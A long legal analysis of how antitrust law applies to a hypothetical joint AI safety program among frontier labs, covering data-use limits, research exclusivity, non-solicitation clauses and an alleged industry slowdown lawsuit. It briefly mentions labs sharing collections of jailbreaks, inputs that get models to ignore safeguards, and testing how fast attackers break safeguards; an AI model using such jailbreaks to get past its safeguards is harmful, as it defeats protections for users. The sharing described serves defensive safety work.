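Some research agreements also qualify for an automatic exemption under *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066* (2023). If the members are competitors, their combined market share can't exceed 25%, so four leading labs would probably not qualify. They might argue that some basic safety research isn't closely related to any particular product, so the limit might not apply to it. A group above the limit isn't presumed to have broken the law, but it needs an individual assessment.

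The regulation also lists "hardcore" restrictions. An agreement that contains one loses the exemption, whatever the members' market share. These restrictions include fixing prices, limiting output or sales, and barring members from research in an unconnected field, or in the same field after the joint work has ended. Clause D is not a hardcore restriction on research if it covers only the program's own field and ends with the program after three years. It would become one if the labs extended it even a few months past the program's end.

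The exemption also requires that all members get full access to the final results as soon as they are available, both for further research and for use in products. Universities and research institutes can agree to use the results only for research, but that option isn't meant for companies that sell products based on them. A "safety only" rule for joint results would therefore be a problem. The same rule for access to a rival's unreleased model would be less of a problem, but if the members don't plan to exploit the results jointly, they must still give one another any existing know-how that is indispensable for using the results. The owner can charge for this know-how, but not so much that the others can't realistically get it.

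### Information sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

The six rival companies in the Frontier Model Forum already share sensitive information under a use limit in a voluntary agreement they signed in March 2025. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the agreement covers flaws in models, threats such as attempts to break into them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients can use the information only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security, such as testing models, detecting misuse and planning for incidents.

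The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that by February 2026 its members had shared security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards. They had also used the arrangement to develop guidance and test data for questions that could help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack. By the Forum's own assessment, not a court's, the sharing has made members' models safer and the Forum's procedures ensure compliance with antitrust law.

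The Forum's agreement helps clause C, because it shows that competitors find a use limit practical. But public descriptions of the agreement by the Forum mention no ban on separate research, so a plaintiff could argue against clause D that the companies apparently share some valuable information without exclusivity. The labs could answer that a collection of jailbreaks is much less sensitive than an unreleased model, and that lending 60 researchers is a bigger commitment than sending reports.

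A use limit doesn't settle every question about purpose. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to help detect adversarial distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's answers without permission. The companies can call this a security threat, and a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. But they also have an obvious commercial interest in stopping cheaper competitors from copying them. They could fairly easily defend sharing the signs of a suspicious account as security work, but agreeing on which customers to refuse would be much riskier.

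Companies outside the Forum may also be at a disadvantage. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that SpaceXAI and smaller companies are not members. It argues that fear of antitrust law has prevented a coordinated response to distillation. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier AI companies. Doing so would make it harder to accuse the members of keeping a useful resource from their competitors.

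### Clause C and a technique that improves both safety and capability

Safety work can be difficult to define. For example, the Forum permits members to use shared information to generate synthetic data (artificial training examples) and fine-tune a model on it to close known safety gaps. The same training might also make the model better at other things.

Suppose one lab shares a method for generating examples that teach a model to notice its own mistakes. A second lab uses the method to fix a safety problem, and its model's dangerous answers fall from 12 to 3 per 1,000. The model also gets better at programming, solving 70% of a set of tasks instead of 62%. Although the second lab used the method for safety, it now has a better product to sell in competition with the lab that shared it.

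If clause C forbade the second lab to sell the improved model, it would directly restrict a member's product and leave customers with the more dangerous version, which would be a poor result for a safety program. But if any safety benefit satisfied the clause, the second lab could apply the method to millions of programming problems and justify this by citing a minor safety benefit. The first lab would then have good reason to stop sharing.

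A workable compromise is to consider what the lab was trying to fix and how much training the fix needed. If 5,000 examples were enough to close the safety gap, the lab should be free to sell the resulting model, including any improvement in its programming ability. If the lab then generated five million more examples to raise the model's programming score, it would be using borrowed material for product development. The members could check this from training records, perhaps through an outside auditor to avoid revealing their product plans to one another.

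The legal position changes if the joint team invented the method. No single lab's secret needs protection, so the strongest reason for the limit disappears. Some safety researchers might still want the limit because they worry that safety research can speed up the development of more powerful models. That concern is serious, but it is a weak antitrust defense. The labs would be agreeing not to use a discovery that could improve their products, on the grounds that the products should improve more slowly. A court could see that as an agreement to limit competition on quality.

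The clause should also exempt methods that a lab already had or developed for itself. A narrower clause C might read:

> Members may use another member's confidential models and materials only to find, measure or reduce safety and security risks. They may sell any model improved by that work, even if it has also become more capable. This clause does not cover information that a member already had, developed independently or lawfully obtained elsewhere. Members may use joint results for any purpose, subject to clauses B and F.

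Independent development would be the hardest part to enforce. A researcher who has spent months studying a rival's model can't forget what she learned, and she may not know which of her later ideas came from it. The labs can reduce the problem by keeping unreleased models on secure computers, logging who uses them, and giving researchers only the access each test requires.

### Clause D and its narrower alternatives

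The labs could cite Bryson's opinion and the treatise to argue that clause D is ancillary and deserves the full rule of reason, and they might well win that argument. But prevailing under the rule of reason would be harder for them than it was for Philips, because Princo had no evidence that Sony would have developed the digital method, while frontier labs already do their own safety research.

Suppose each of the four labs had 50 people working in the field before the program began. If the labs sent 15 each to the program and clause D ended their other work in the field, the total would fall from 200 researchers to 60. A plaintiff could call this a 70% cut in research. The labs might reply that the joint team avoids duplication and can study models that no lab could examine alone. They would still have to explain why the other 140 people had to stop.

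Clause D could also restrict the labs' products. A lab has to study how its own model fails before it can sell the model responsibly. If "the same field" includes that work, the clause gives the program control over part of every member's product development. If it doesn't, the contract needs to define what the field covers.

Clause D is also a poor way to prevent the free riding that worries the labs. A lab with a good idea could obey the clause, keep the idea to itself for three years, and start work on it when the program ends. A more effective agreement would specify what each member must contribute, such as 15 researchers with particular skills, a certain amount of computing power, and access to named models. A member that fell short could pay the difference. Every lab could then do as much additional research as it liked.

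Some temporary exclusivity might be easier to justify. If the program is running one very expensive experiment for nine months, members could agree not to duplicate it during that time. This would save money and leave members free to do other research in the field, but it would also delay an independent check on the result.

The members could also restrict only the people who have seen the most sensitive material. For example, a researcher who has studied how a rival's unreleased model works might agree not to build a similar feature for her own lab for six months. Her colleagues could still build it, and she could still do other safety research. This restriction comes much closer to the exception in the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act* because it protects particular information from misuse. The labs would need to show that a promise of confidentiality was not enough, and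 that the information would stay valuable for about six months.

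## Non-solicitation clauses: the Silicon Valley cases, Aya and Deslandes

Clause E of the example program forbids members from soliciting one another's seconded staff during the program and for 12 months after it ends, so that a lab can lend researchers without losing them to rivals. But the members are competing employers, and Section 1 protects competition for workers as well as for customers. The Justice Department has treated some similar promises as illegal per se, but a federal appeals court upheld one in 2021 because it served a real collaboration.

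### The "do not cold call" agreements

In September 2010 the Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over five recruiting agreements, each between two of the companies. Apple had agreements with Google, Adobe and Pixar, and Google also had agreements with Intel and Intuit. According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Adobe Systems, Inc., et al* (2010), both companies in four of the agreements promised not to "cold call" each other's employees, which meant contacting anyone who had not applied for a job. In the agreement between Google and Intuit, only Google made that promise. All the companies could still hire people who applied on their own.

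Senior executives made and enforced the agreements, and the companies did not tell their employees about them. Apple and Google kept lists of companies that their recruiters could not call. Adobe accepted Apple's proposal because it expected retaliation if it refused. In March 2007, Steve Jobs of Apple complained to Google's chief executive about a recruiter who had approached an Apple engineer, and Google fired the recruiter.

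An agreement like this can lower pay even though it never blocks a hire. Suppose an engineer earns $150,000 and isn't looking for a job. A rival calls and offers $180,000, so she either leaves or gets a raise to stay. Her colleagues hear about it and ask for raises too. If the agreement keeps the rival from calling, none of them learns what their skills are worth.

The department compared the agreements to one in a 1988 case, in which two booking agents for movie theaters had agreed not to solicit each other's customers. The agents pointed out that they could still accept customers who came to them unasked, but the Sixth Circuit held the agreement illegal per se. The labs therefore can't defend clause E simply by saying researchers remain free to apply for jobs.

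### Why the agreements were not ancillary

Some of the six companies worked together on real projects, and a few shared board members. The Department of Justice still called the agreements naked restraints because they were not tied to any particular project. They covered every employee, including those with little or no role in the joint work, and had no end date. The companies had also collaborated successfully with other firms under narrower hiring restrictions or none, which suggested that they didn't need the broad ones.

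The department said that a restraint broader than reasonably necessary is not ancillary and is "properly treated as per se unlawful." A carelessly drafted clause that covers too many people might therefore lose the doctrine's protection altogether.

The companies settled with the department, so no court ruled on its theory in that case. Their employees then brought a class action, and in 2012 Judge Lucy Koh held that they had plausibly alleged a per se violation. The class had more than 64,000 members. Pixar and Intuit settled for $20 million together with Lucasfilm, which the department had sued separately. Koh rejected a $324.5 million settlement with Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel as too low, and in 2015 she approved one of $415 million. The $435 million total was less than $7,000 per employee before legal fees. The employees' expert had estimated their losses at about $3 billion.

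### The decree's conditions for a lawful clause

The consent decree barred the six companies from agreeing with anyone not to solicit, cold call, recruit or otherwise compete for employees. But it made an exception for promises that were reasonably necessary for a legitimate collaboration, such as a joint venture or joint development project. If the collaboration had a written contract, the non-solicitation clause had to meet five conditions:

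1. It had to name the specific agreement to which it was ancillary.
2. It could affect only employees whom the companies expected to be directly involved.
3. It had to identify those employees with reasonable specificity.
4. It had to end on a specific date or with a specific event.
5. All the parties had to sign it, including any changes.

The companies also had to give their employees accessible notice of these agreements. Each company could still decide on its own not to recruit from another, as long as it didn't ask or pressure anyone else to do the same.

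The decree was a settlement that bound only six companies, and it expired after five years. A clause that met all the decree's conditions was still subject to the rule of reason and could violate state law. But the conditions are a useful checklist for the labs, because they show what the department considered a properly limited clause.

### Aya v. AMN: a clause that served a collaboration

AMN and Aya were competing agencies that supplied hospitals with travel nurses, who take temporary assignments away from home. When AMN didn't have enough nurses, it passed some of the work to other agencies, including Aya. In return, Aya promised not to solicit AMN's employees. Justia's *Aya Healthcare Services, Inc. v. AMN Healthcare, Inc.* (2021) recounts that Aya began soliciting AMN's recruiters in 2015. AMN temporarily cut off Aya's access to its platform, the two companies ended their relationship,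 and Aya sued.

The Ninth Circuit ruled for AMN, holding that the promise was ancillary because it was reasonably necessary to a collaboration that benefited competition. Together the two agencies could supply hospitals with nurses that AMN could not provide alone. AMN would have had less reason to share its work if Aya could use the relationship to hire away AMN's recruiters.

Aya could still have won under the rule of reason, but it failed at the first step because it did not show that the promise had a substantial anticompetitive effect. Losing potential recruits may have hurt Aya, but antitrust law requires harm to competition as a whole. Evidence that recruiters' pay had fallen across the industry or that hospitals were getting fewer nurses, for instance, might have shown such harm.

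The decision is the best authority for clause E, especially since a lawsuit against AI labs could easily begin in California, where the Ninth Circuit's decisions are binding. A lab that lends researchers to a program faces much the same risk as AMN. But the plaintiff in *Aya* was a company that had agreed to the clause, whereas a researcher suing over clause E would not have agreed to it and could offer evidence about her own pay and the offers she never received. The four labs might also have much more power over her job market.

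### Deslandes v. McDonald's: what the clause was doing

Two years later the Seventh Circuit was much less willing to accept a restraint as ancillary. Until recently, every McDonald's franchise owner promised not to hire anyone who worked for McDonald's or another franchise, or had in the previous six months, and a related clause banned solicitation. According to FindLaw's *Deslandes v. McDonald's USA, LLC*, two workers sued because the clauses had kept them from taking better-paid jobs at other franchises.

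The trial judge dismissed the case. He thought the hiring ban was ancillary because it was part of a franchise agreement, and each new restaurant increased the supply of food. The rule of reason therefore applied, and the workers had not alleged that McDonald's had market power, even after the judge invited them to.

On appeal, Judge Easterbrook agreed that the plaintiffs could no longer rely on the rule of reason. One of them lived within ten miles of 517 quick-service restaurants, so McDonald's jobs alone were not a market. But a plaintiff doesn't need to prove market power to win under the per se rule, and Easterbrook thought the trial judge had rejected the per se claim too early.

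He gave two reasons. First, the judge had used a benefit to customers, more food, to excuse a harm to workers. Second, the hiring ban might have had nothing to do with selling more food, and might only have increased the franchises' profits by keeping wages down.

Easterbrook used training to explain the difference. If one franchise pays to train a worker, another that offers no training can hire her away with a higher wage and profit from the first one's investment. A temporary hiring ban could prevent this and make the training worthwhile. But if the worker paid for her own training by accepting low wages at first, a hiring ban would stop her from getting the higher pay her skills could earn elsewhere, and the franchise would keep the benefit of her investment.

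The terms of the ban fitted the first explanation poorly. Easterbrook asked why it stopped a restaurant in North Dakota from hiring a worker in North Carolina, when restaurant jobs are local. He also asked why it lasted throughout a worker's employment plus six months, when a franchise might recover its training costs much sooner. He sent the case back for evidence on these questions.

Easterbrook's first reason supports the American Antitrust Institute's view that benefits to customers can't excuse harm to workers, so the labs would be wise to show that clause E benefits researchers too. They might argue that no lab would offer these secondments without some protection, and that the researchers gain experience with models they could not otherwise study.

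### Who must prove ancillarity, and when

When a defendant asks a court to dismiss a case before either side has had to hand over documents or question witnesses, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they could support a claim. In *Deslandes*, Easterbrook held that ancillarity is a defense, and that a complaint doesn't have to anticipate defenses. Judge Kenneth Ripple agreed and wrote separately that the defendants had the burden of establishing it. The Justice Department took the same view in its February 2026 filing in Florida.

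Ripple also suggested that a court might sometimes need little economic analysis. A restraint whose scope and duration are plainly too broad is hard to justify as reasonably necessary. A defendant could therefore lose the argument largely on the wording of the contract, though it would usually need evidence to win.

*Aya* is consistent with this on timing, because the Ninth Circuit was reviewing a summary judgment, which comes after the parties have had a chance to gather evidence. But some trial judges have accepted ancillarity and dismissed claims about hiring restrictions before any discovery. The American Antitrust Institute criticizes two such decisions, *Ogden v. Little Caesar* (2019), about a pizza chain's franchises, and *Giordano v. Saks* (2023), about a department store and luxury brands that sold goods in its stores.

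*Deslandes* may also conflict with Easterbrook's own earlier opinion in *Polk Bros.*, the 1985 case about cooperation and productivity. Sweat argues in *Deslandes v. McDonald's* that the decision directly contradicts it. In *Polk Bros.*, Easterbrook wrote that a court must use the rule of reason if an agreement arguably promoted productivity when the parties adopted it. "Arguably" sounds like a much lighter burden than proof. The cases may be reconcilable because the defendants in *Polk Bros.* had already been through a trial, so the judges could see what their restraint was for.

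Shearman & Sterling's *New Seventh Circuit Decision Brings Increased Risk for No-Hire Non-Solicitation Clauses* (2023) predicted that plaintiffs would cite the new decision to reach discovery. Defendants, however, could cite Easterbrook's remark that the questions were "potentially complex" to argue that the per se rule is unsuitable for them.

In its May 2026 comments to the agencies, the American Antitrust Institute asked them to state that courts cannot find a restraint ancillary on the pleadings, without hard evidence. It pointed out that McDonald's had already removed the hiring restrictions from its franchise agreements, which showed that the agreements could work without them. The defendants in such cases also hold most of the evidence of why they wanted the restraint.

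The institute's quick-look proposal goes further than *Deslandes* and might have changed the result in *Aya*. If the court had treated the promise as a way of dividing up workers, AMN would have had to prove the promise's benefits before Aya had to prove any harm.

The main objection to the institute's approach is cost. A plaintiff might sue over a collaboration that benefits competition in the hope that the defendants would settle to avoid discovery, although the institute says that nobody has a reason to bring such a case. Four labs could spend millions of dollars on lawyers, and have to hand over sensitive documents about unreleased models, to defend a clause that covers 60 people. But researchers usually can't find out why the labs wanted a clause without seeing those documents. A judge could reduce the cost by allowing discovery on ancillarity first and on market power later.

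### Federal guidelines and recent enforcement

In their most recent guidance on these clauses, the *Antitrust Guidelines for Business Activities Affecting Workers* (2025), the Department of Justice and FTC warn that agreements not to solicit or hire workers can be crimes. These include agreements not to cold-call workers, even if the workers can still apply. But in a footnote citing *Aya*, the agencies say that such agreements may need a fuller analysis when they are subordinate to a broader collaboration and reasonably necessary to it.

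The guidelines also warn companies in a joint venture about sharing information on pay. This matters to a program that borrows staff from four employers, because the members need to divide the cost. They could charge a flat amount per researcher, such as $500,000 a year, so that none has to reveal what it pays a particular person.

The agencies issued the guidelines four days before the change of administration in January 2025, after a 3–2 vote at the Federal Trade Commission. Andrew Ferguson, now its chairman, was one of the two dissenters, according to the National Law Review's *New Antitrust Guidance Provides Ground Rules for Labor Markets* (2025). In its preview of 2026, the law firm Wilson Sonsini noted that the agencies had not formally withdrawn the guidelines, but it advised companies to pay more attention to what the current agencies do. The agencies' inquiry into new collaboration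 guidelines also covers labor collaborations, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

Ferguson has continued to pursue these cases despite his dissent. In February 2025 he announced a labor markets task force whose priorities include non-solicitation and no-hire agreements. In December 2025 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Adamas, a building services company whose contracts stopped its customers from hiring its workers. According to Business Law Today's *Labor Markets*, the FTC relied partly on Section 1 in its complaint and alleged that Adamas could have achieved any legitimate aim by significantly less restrictive means. The order became final on February 12, 2026, and followed two similar orders against other building services companies, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

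The Justice Department has had more trouble with criminal cases. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and FTC Issue New Antitrust Guidelines* (2025) notes that the guidelines followed several high-profile trial losses. In 2022 a jury acquitted the dialysis company DaVita and its former chief executive of conspiring with other companies not to solicit employees. In 2023 a Connecticut judge acquitted six aerospace managers before the jury could decide, partly because their hiring agreement had so many exceptions that engineers kept moving between the companies. The department won its first jury conviction in a labor case in April 2025, but for fixing nurses' wages rather than for a non-solicitation agreement.

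Private plaintiffs have also struggled. In June 2026 a federal judge in Illinois refused to let former healthcare workers sue DaVita and two surgery companies as a class, because the proposed class was too diverse, according to Law360's *Judge Won't Certify Class Of Health Workers In No-Poach Suit*. Most healthcare workers would lose too little to sue alone, but an AI researcher might not need a class. If clause E cost her a job that paid $500,000 a year more, her damages for one year would be $1.5 million, because antitrust damages are tripled.

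European enforcers have become stricter too. In June 2025 the European Commission fined the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for a cartel that included an agreement not to poach each other's employees. The no-poach agreement began as a limited hiring restriction in a shareholders' contract signed when Delivery Hero bought a minority stake in Glovo, and later grew into a general promise not to approach each other's staff. Labs with a narrow clause should make sure their recruiters don't treat it as a broader agreement.

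### Clause E as drafted

The number of people affected depends heavily on how the labs word the clause. Suppose, as before, that the four labs have 200 researchers in the field, of whom 60 are secondees. The labs could choose among three versions:

| Version | Researchers covered | What the other members may not do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause E as drafted | 60 secondees | Solicit them | Can last for years after a researcher leaves the program |
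| Hiring ban | 60 secondees | Hire them, even if they apply | Blocks moves that the researchers themselves want |
| All safety researchers | 200, including 140 outside the program | Solicit them | Mostly covers people the program never borrowed |

Clause E as drafted largely meets the decree's conditions. It is part of a named collaboration, covers only people who work on that collaboration, and has an end date. The labs would still need to list the secondees, update the list when secondees join or leave, and tell everyone on it about the clause.

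The labs should expect Easterbrook's question about what the clause does for the program. Protecting their investment in training is a weak answer, because many AI researchers learned their skills at a university or a previous employer. A stronger answer is that the program gives three rivals a close view of each lab's best people. A recruiter normally has to guess who did the important work on a project, but a member of the joint team would know. Without the clause, each lab would therefore have a reason to keep its best people out of the program.

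A plaintiff could reply that the program loses nothing when a researcher moves from one member to another, because her new employer could leave her on the joint team. This is partly right, because the clause protects the lab that lent her. The members therefore need evidence that labs would lend fewer or weaker researchers without it. A message written before the dispute, in which a research director refused to send a key employee without that protection, would help a great deal.

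Members could also offer retention bonuses, such as $200,000 to each secondee who stays until six months after the secondment. This would protect each lab without an agreement among competitors, and the researcher could still leave if a rival offered enough. The labs could object that a rival can match the bonus, but employers often compete for workers by matching such payments.

The length of the clause is its biggest problem. The program lasts 36 months, and the ban continues for 12 more. A researcher who joins at the start and returns to her lab after six months would remain covered for another 42 months, even though her rivals' knowledge of her work would soon be out of date. A better clause would start the clock when each person leaves the program:

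> During a researcher's secondment and for six months afterward, no other member may directly solicit that researcher. The attached list names everyone covered, and each of them has received a copy of this clause. Members may advertise jobs publicly, reply to any researcher who contacts them first, and hire anyone who applies.

The six-month period would stop a member from making an offer on the researcher's last day. The labs would need to explain why a shorter period would not be enough, but they would be defending a much smaller restriction.

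This version would probably qualify as ancillary under *Aya*, and the outcome under the rule of reason would then depend largely on how the job market is defined. The four labs may employ only a small part of all machine learning researchers, but they might have 200 of the 250 jobs (80%) for people who can test frontier models for dangerous behavior. A specialist in this field might have only a few other employers to choose from, whereas the McDonald's worker had hundreds of other restaurants nearby.

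### A ban on hiring the 60 secondees

Suppose clause E also stopped members from hiring secondees who applied on their own. It would cover the same 60 people but restrict them much more. The original clause lets the other three labs hire a researcher who dislikes her job and writes to them, but this one would make them turn her down for as long as four years.

The explanation for the original clause doesn't justify blocking researchers who apply on their own. A ban on solicitation stops rivals from using the program to find people to recruit, but a researcher who applies elsewhere may have reasons unrelated to the program. She might think her own lab is careless about safety. If she can't move to a more careful one, her employer has less reason to improve.

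A ban on solicitation alone may be easy to evade, since a rival can hint over lunch that an application would be welcome. The labs could address this by defining solicitation to include hints and keeping records of who made the first contact. Letting members hire only with the current employer's consent would not help much, because the Department of Justice and FTC also treat an agreement to ask permission first as a no-poach agreement.

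California law adds to the risk. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids most contracts that keep people from practicing their profession. According to the law firm Littler, California's Supreme Court applies a rule of reason to restraints between businesses but a stricter rule to restraints between employers and their employees. A lab generally could not enforce its own researcher's promise not to join a competitor, so a court might be suspicious if four labs tried to get the same result through promises to one another.

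A hiring ban might be defensible if it covered only a few people for a short time. If a researcher is halfway through a three-month test that nobody else can run, the members might agree not to hire her away until it ends. Even in that case, they could let her accept a new job during the test, as long as it starts afterward.

### A ban covering all 200 safety researchers

The other variant would forbid members to solicit any safety researcher at another member, whether or not that person had worked on the program. It would cover 140 more people than clause E, so 70% of those affected would have no direct connection to the joint work. This is very close to what the Silicon Valley companies did. The variant fails the decree's second condition, and the Justice Department could argue that its breadth makes it a naked restraint.

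A California appeals court dealt with a smaller version of this problem in *VL Systems v. Unisen* (2007). A consulting company's contract barred its client from hiring any of the company's employees for a year after the contract ended. The client hired one who had never worked on its project, and the court refused to enforce the ban. It suggested that a narrower clause, limited to soliciting people who had worked for the client, might have been enforceable. The 140 researchers outside the program are in the same position as that employee.

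The labs' best argument would be that secondees talk about their colleagues. A rival might learn through the program that a researcher back at one lab had found an important flaw, and then try to hire her. But the members could address this by banning the use of confidential program information for recruiting. That would protect what the labs share and still let their recruiters find the same researcher through her published papers.

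The labs would also have to decide who counts as a safety researcher. An engineer who makes a model refuse dangerous requests may spend the next month making it better at programming. If the labs define the term broadly to avoid disputes, the ban could extend from 200 people to much of their technical staff. A narrow definition would require each lab to tell its competitors which employees the ban covers, giving them a list of the people it most wants to keep.

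## Holding back model releases: Buist v. Anthropic, 2026

Clause G of the example program stops a lab from selling a finished model that has failed a joint test until the other three members agree. The courts may soon have to consider a much broader agreement. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, filed in the Northern District of California on September 18, 2026, four chatbot subscribers allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their models. News reports up to early December mentioned no ruling, so the agreement remains an allegation.

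### What the subscribers allege

The plaintiffs are paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent every other paying subscriber in the country, which a judge would have to approve. They are asking for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

Their case rests mainly on a few days of public statements:

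- On September 12, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day.
- On September 14, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work.
- On September 15, Chris Lehane, who runs policy at OpenAI, said that its joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier.

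Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. They say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public." They have no internal emails, meeting minutes or confidential witnesses.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that companies had to slow down so safety work could catch up. He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Second, AI companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress." Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that some of the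 second step, the one that matters for antitrust law, was "legally challenging" and would need government support. He suggested that the government issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations," according to the Associated Press.

The plaintiffs cite that request to allege that the companies knew the risk and went ahead without a waiver. A company that asks whether a plan is legal isn't admitting that the plan is illegal, and courts would discourage caution if they treated the question as a confession. But the request does make it harder for Anthropic to say that nobody had coordination in mind.

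The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. *Chatbot subscribers accuse AI giants of antitrust law breach* (So, 2026) explains that they also accept that each company may slow down on its own and that all of them may lobby for regulation or an exemption. They object that the companies replaced "individual accountability" with "collective restraint." They cite a July statement in which senior staff at leading labs gave "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" as a reason for governments to act. The plaintiffs treat this pressure as evidence that competition was working until the companies agreed to weaken it.

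### Whether public agreement is an agreement

To survive a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs need facts that make an agreement plausible. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behavior by competitors isn't enough, because each may have made the same choice for its own reasons. The *Buist* plaintiffs have more than similar behavior, because the executives were responding directly to a proposal for joint action.

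They might cite *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). The manager of two Texas cinema chains wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight on each letter, and asked them to make other cinemas charge minimum ticket prices. The Supreme Court upheld a finding of conspiracy without direct proof that the distributors had discussed the plan among themselves. The Court held that knowing the plan called for joint action and taking part in it was enough.

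The labs have a good reply, which is that the distributors actually imposed the restrictions, whereas three executives who praise a fourth's essay haven't necessarily promised to do anything. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. If some of the coordination still needed government support, the companies may not have agreed on it yet. Altman said that OpenAI could "begin the work of providing this confidence" without an exemption, which might mean a joint slowdown or common safety tests. Lehane's statement, as Stan reports it, didn't include SpaceXAI, so the case against that company looks weaker.

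The labs could also argue that their executives were taking part in a public debate. That defense would protect a request to Congress, but announcing a private agreement wouldn't protect it. The record of what the companies did during those weeks of joint work would probably matter more than the essay, but the plaintiffs can't get it unless the case reaches discovery.

### Why a slowdown looks like an output restriction

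In NCAA v. Board of Regents, a 1984 case about televised football, the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn agreements between competitors to limit output as illegal per se. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause would be this kind of agreement, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

A company's output includes its new and improved products, which weakens a possible defense that the labs would still serve every customer who wanted a subscription. In the pollution case, the government sued the carmakers for allegedly agreeing to delay a better device, even though they didn't make fewer cars. The *Buist* plaintiffs say that subscribers lose in a similar way, because they pay for a service that improves more slowly than it would have under competition.

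Suppose an agreement delays a better model by six months, and the model would have been worth an extra $5 a month to each subscriber at the same price. Each subscriber loses $30, so ten million subscribers lose $300 million, or $900 million once damages are tripled. The plaintiffs would have trouble proving such losses, because they would have to show that the better model would have been ready, that the agreement delayed it, and that the company wouldn't have charged more for it. They also sued only six days after the essay appeared, which left little time for losses to build up. An injunction may be easier to get, since the law lets a court stop an agreement that threatens a loss.

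Whether a court would use the per se rule is also uncertain. The Supreme Court reserves it for restraints that judges know well enough to condemn without a closer look, and no court has long experience with agreements about the speed of AI progress. The labs would argue for the rule of reason on that basis. A plaintiff would respond that competitors who limit output can't escape the per se rule just because their industry is new.

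One line in Amodei's essay would help the plaintiff. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." A company that slows down normally loses customers to a faster one, and antitrust law exists largely to preserve that pressure. Many safety researchers see the same pressure as the reason companies need to coordinate.

### What a hold would have to do for the research

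A standalone agreement to hold back model releases would be a naked restraint. If the labs attached it to a research program with a lawful main purpose, they could argue that it was ancillary, but they would have to explain what the researchers could not do, or could not do as well, if the model were on sale.

For most tests, it is difficult to show that the joint research requires holding back a release, because the lab can copy the model. The joint team could finish the same test on a frozen copy while the lab sold another.

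Some tests may require a lab to delay a model's release. A program may promise to examine models before release, while the developer still has time to fix what the team finds. If a lab could sell a model the day after submitting it, the team might spend weeks on results that came too late to prevent harm. Release might also spoil an experiment. A measurement of how long skilled attackers take to break a model's safeguards is worthless once users start posting successful attacks online.

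Both explanations support a hold that ends with the test. Suppose the limit is 21 days. Felstead cites a finding by METR, an institute that evaluates AI models, that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, task length grows by about 13% in three weeks, and the hold would delay at most that much progress for one model. If the lab would spend those weeks on its own final tests anyway, the hold may cause no delay.

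A general slowdown would restrict competition much more. If it lengthened the doubling time for the length of tasks models can complete from four months to eight, that length would grow 2.8-fold in a year instead of eightfold. The slowdown would also apply to models that had passed every test and to models the joint team had never examined.

Amodei argues that an extra year or two could greatly improve alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. He may be right, and researchers in the program would benefit from the time. But so would every other safety researcher, which weakens the legal argument. Drug researchers would also have more time to study side effects if companies agreed to introduce fewer drugs. To be ancillary, the slowdown would have to serve the labs' joint work specifically, rather than research in general.

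### Professional Engineers and the argument that competition is dangerous

If the labs can't connect a hold to their research, they will have to justify it by arguing that fast competition in AI is dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected this kind of argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978).

The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to bid against one another on price. A client had to choose an engineer on reputation and ability before negotiating a fee. If they couldn't agree, the client could move on to another engineer, but could never ask several for prices and compare them. The society argued that bidding would push engineers to do cheap, careless work and endanger the public with unsafe buildings and bridges.

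Justice Stevens rejected the society's defense without deciding whether the society was right about the danger. He called the defense "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Congress had assumed that competition produces better goods as well as lower prices, and a court could not excuse a restraint by finding that assumption wrong for one industry. Badly made cars, drugs and aircraft parts can also hurt people, Stevens noted, so companies in much of the economy could claim a defense based on danger.

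He left some room for professional rules. A rule that helps clients judge quality, for example by stopping engineers from making deceptive claims, may promote competition and so pass the rule of reason. This reasoning could support the example program's tests because they give customers information about a model. A release hold is more like the ban on bidding, since it removes a choice that customers would otherwise have. Two justices agreed that the ban was illegal but objected to defining the rule of reason so narrowly.

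The Supreme Court has not changed its position since. In Alston, it cited the engineers' case when it refused to make an exception for the social aims of college sports, and it told the colleges to take such arguments to Congress.

### Whether catastrophic risk is different

Felstead suggests that the labs might distinguish the engineers' case on the ground that the risks of frontier AI are catastrophic, widely spread, and borne largely by people who have nothing to do with the sale. A court might therefore be more sympathetic to a pause if a failed test triggered it and someone monitored it.

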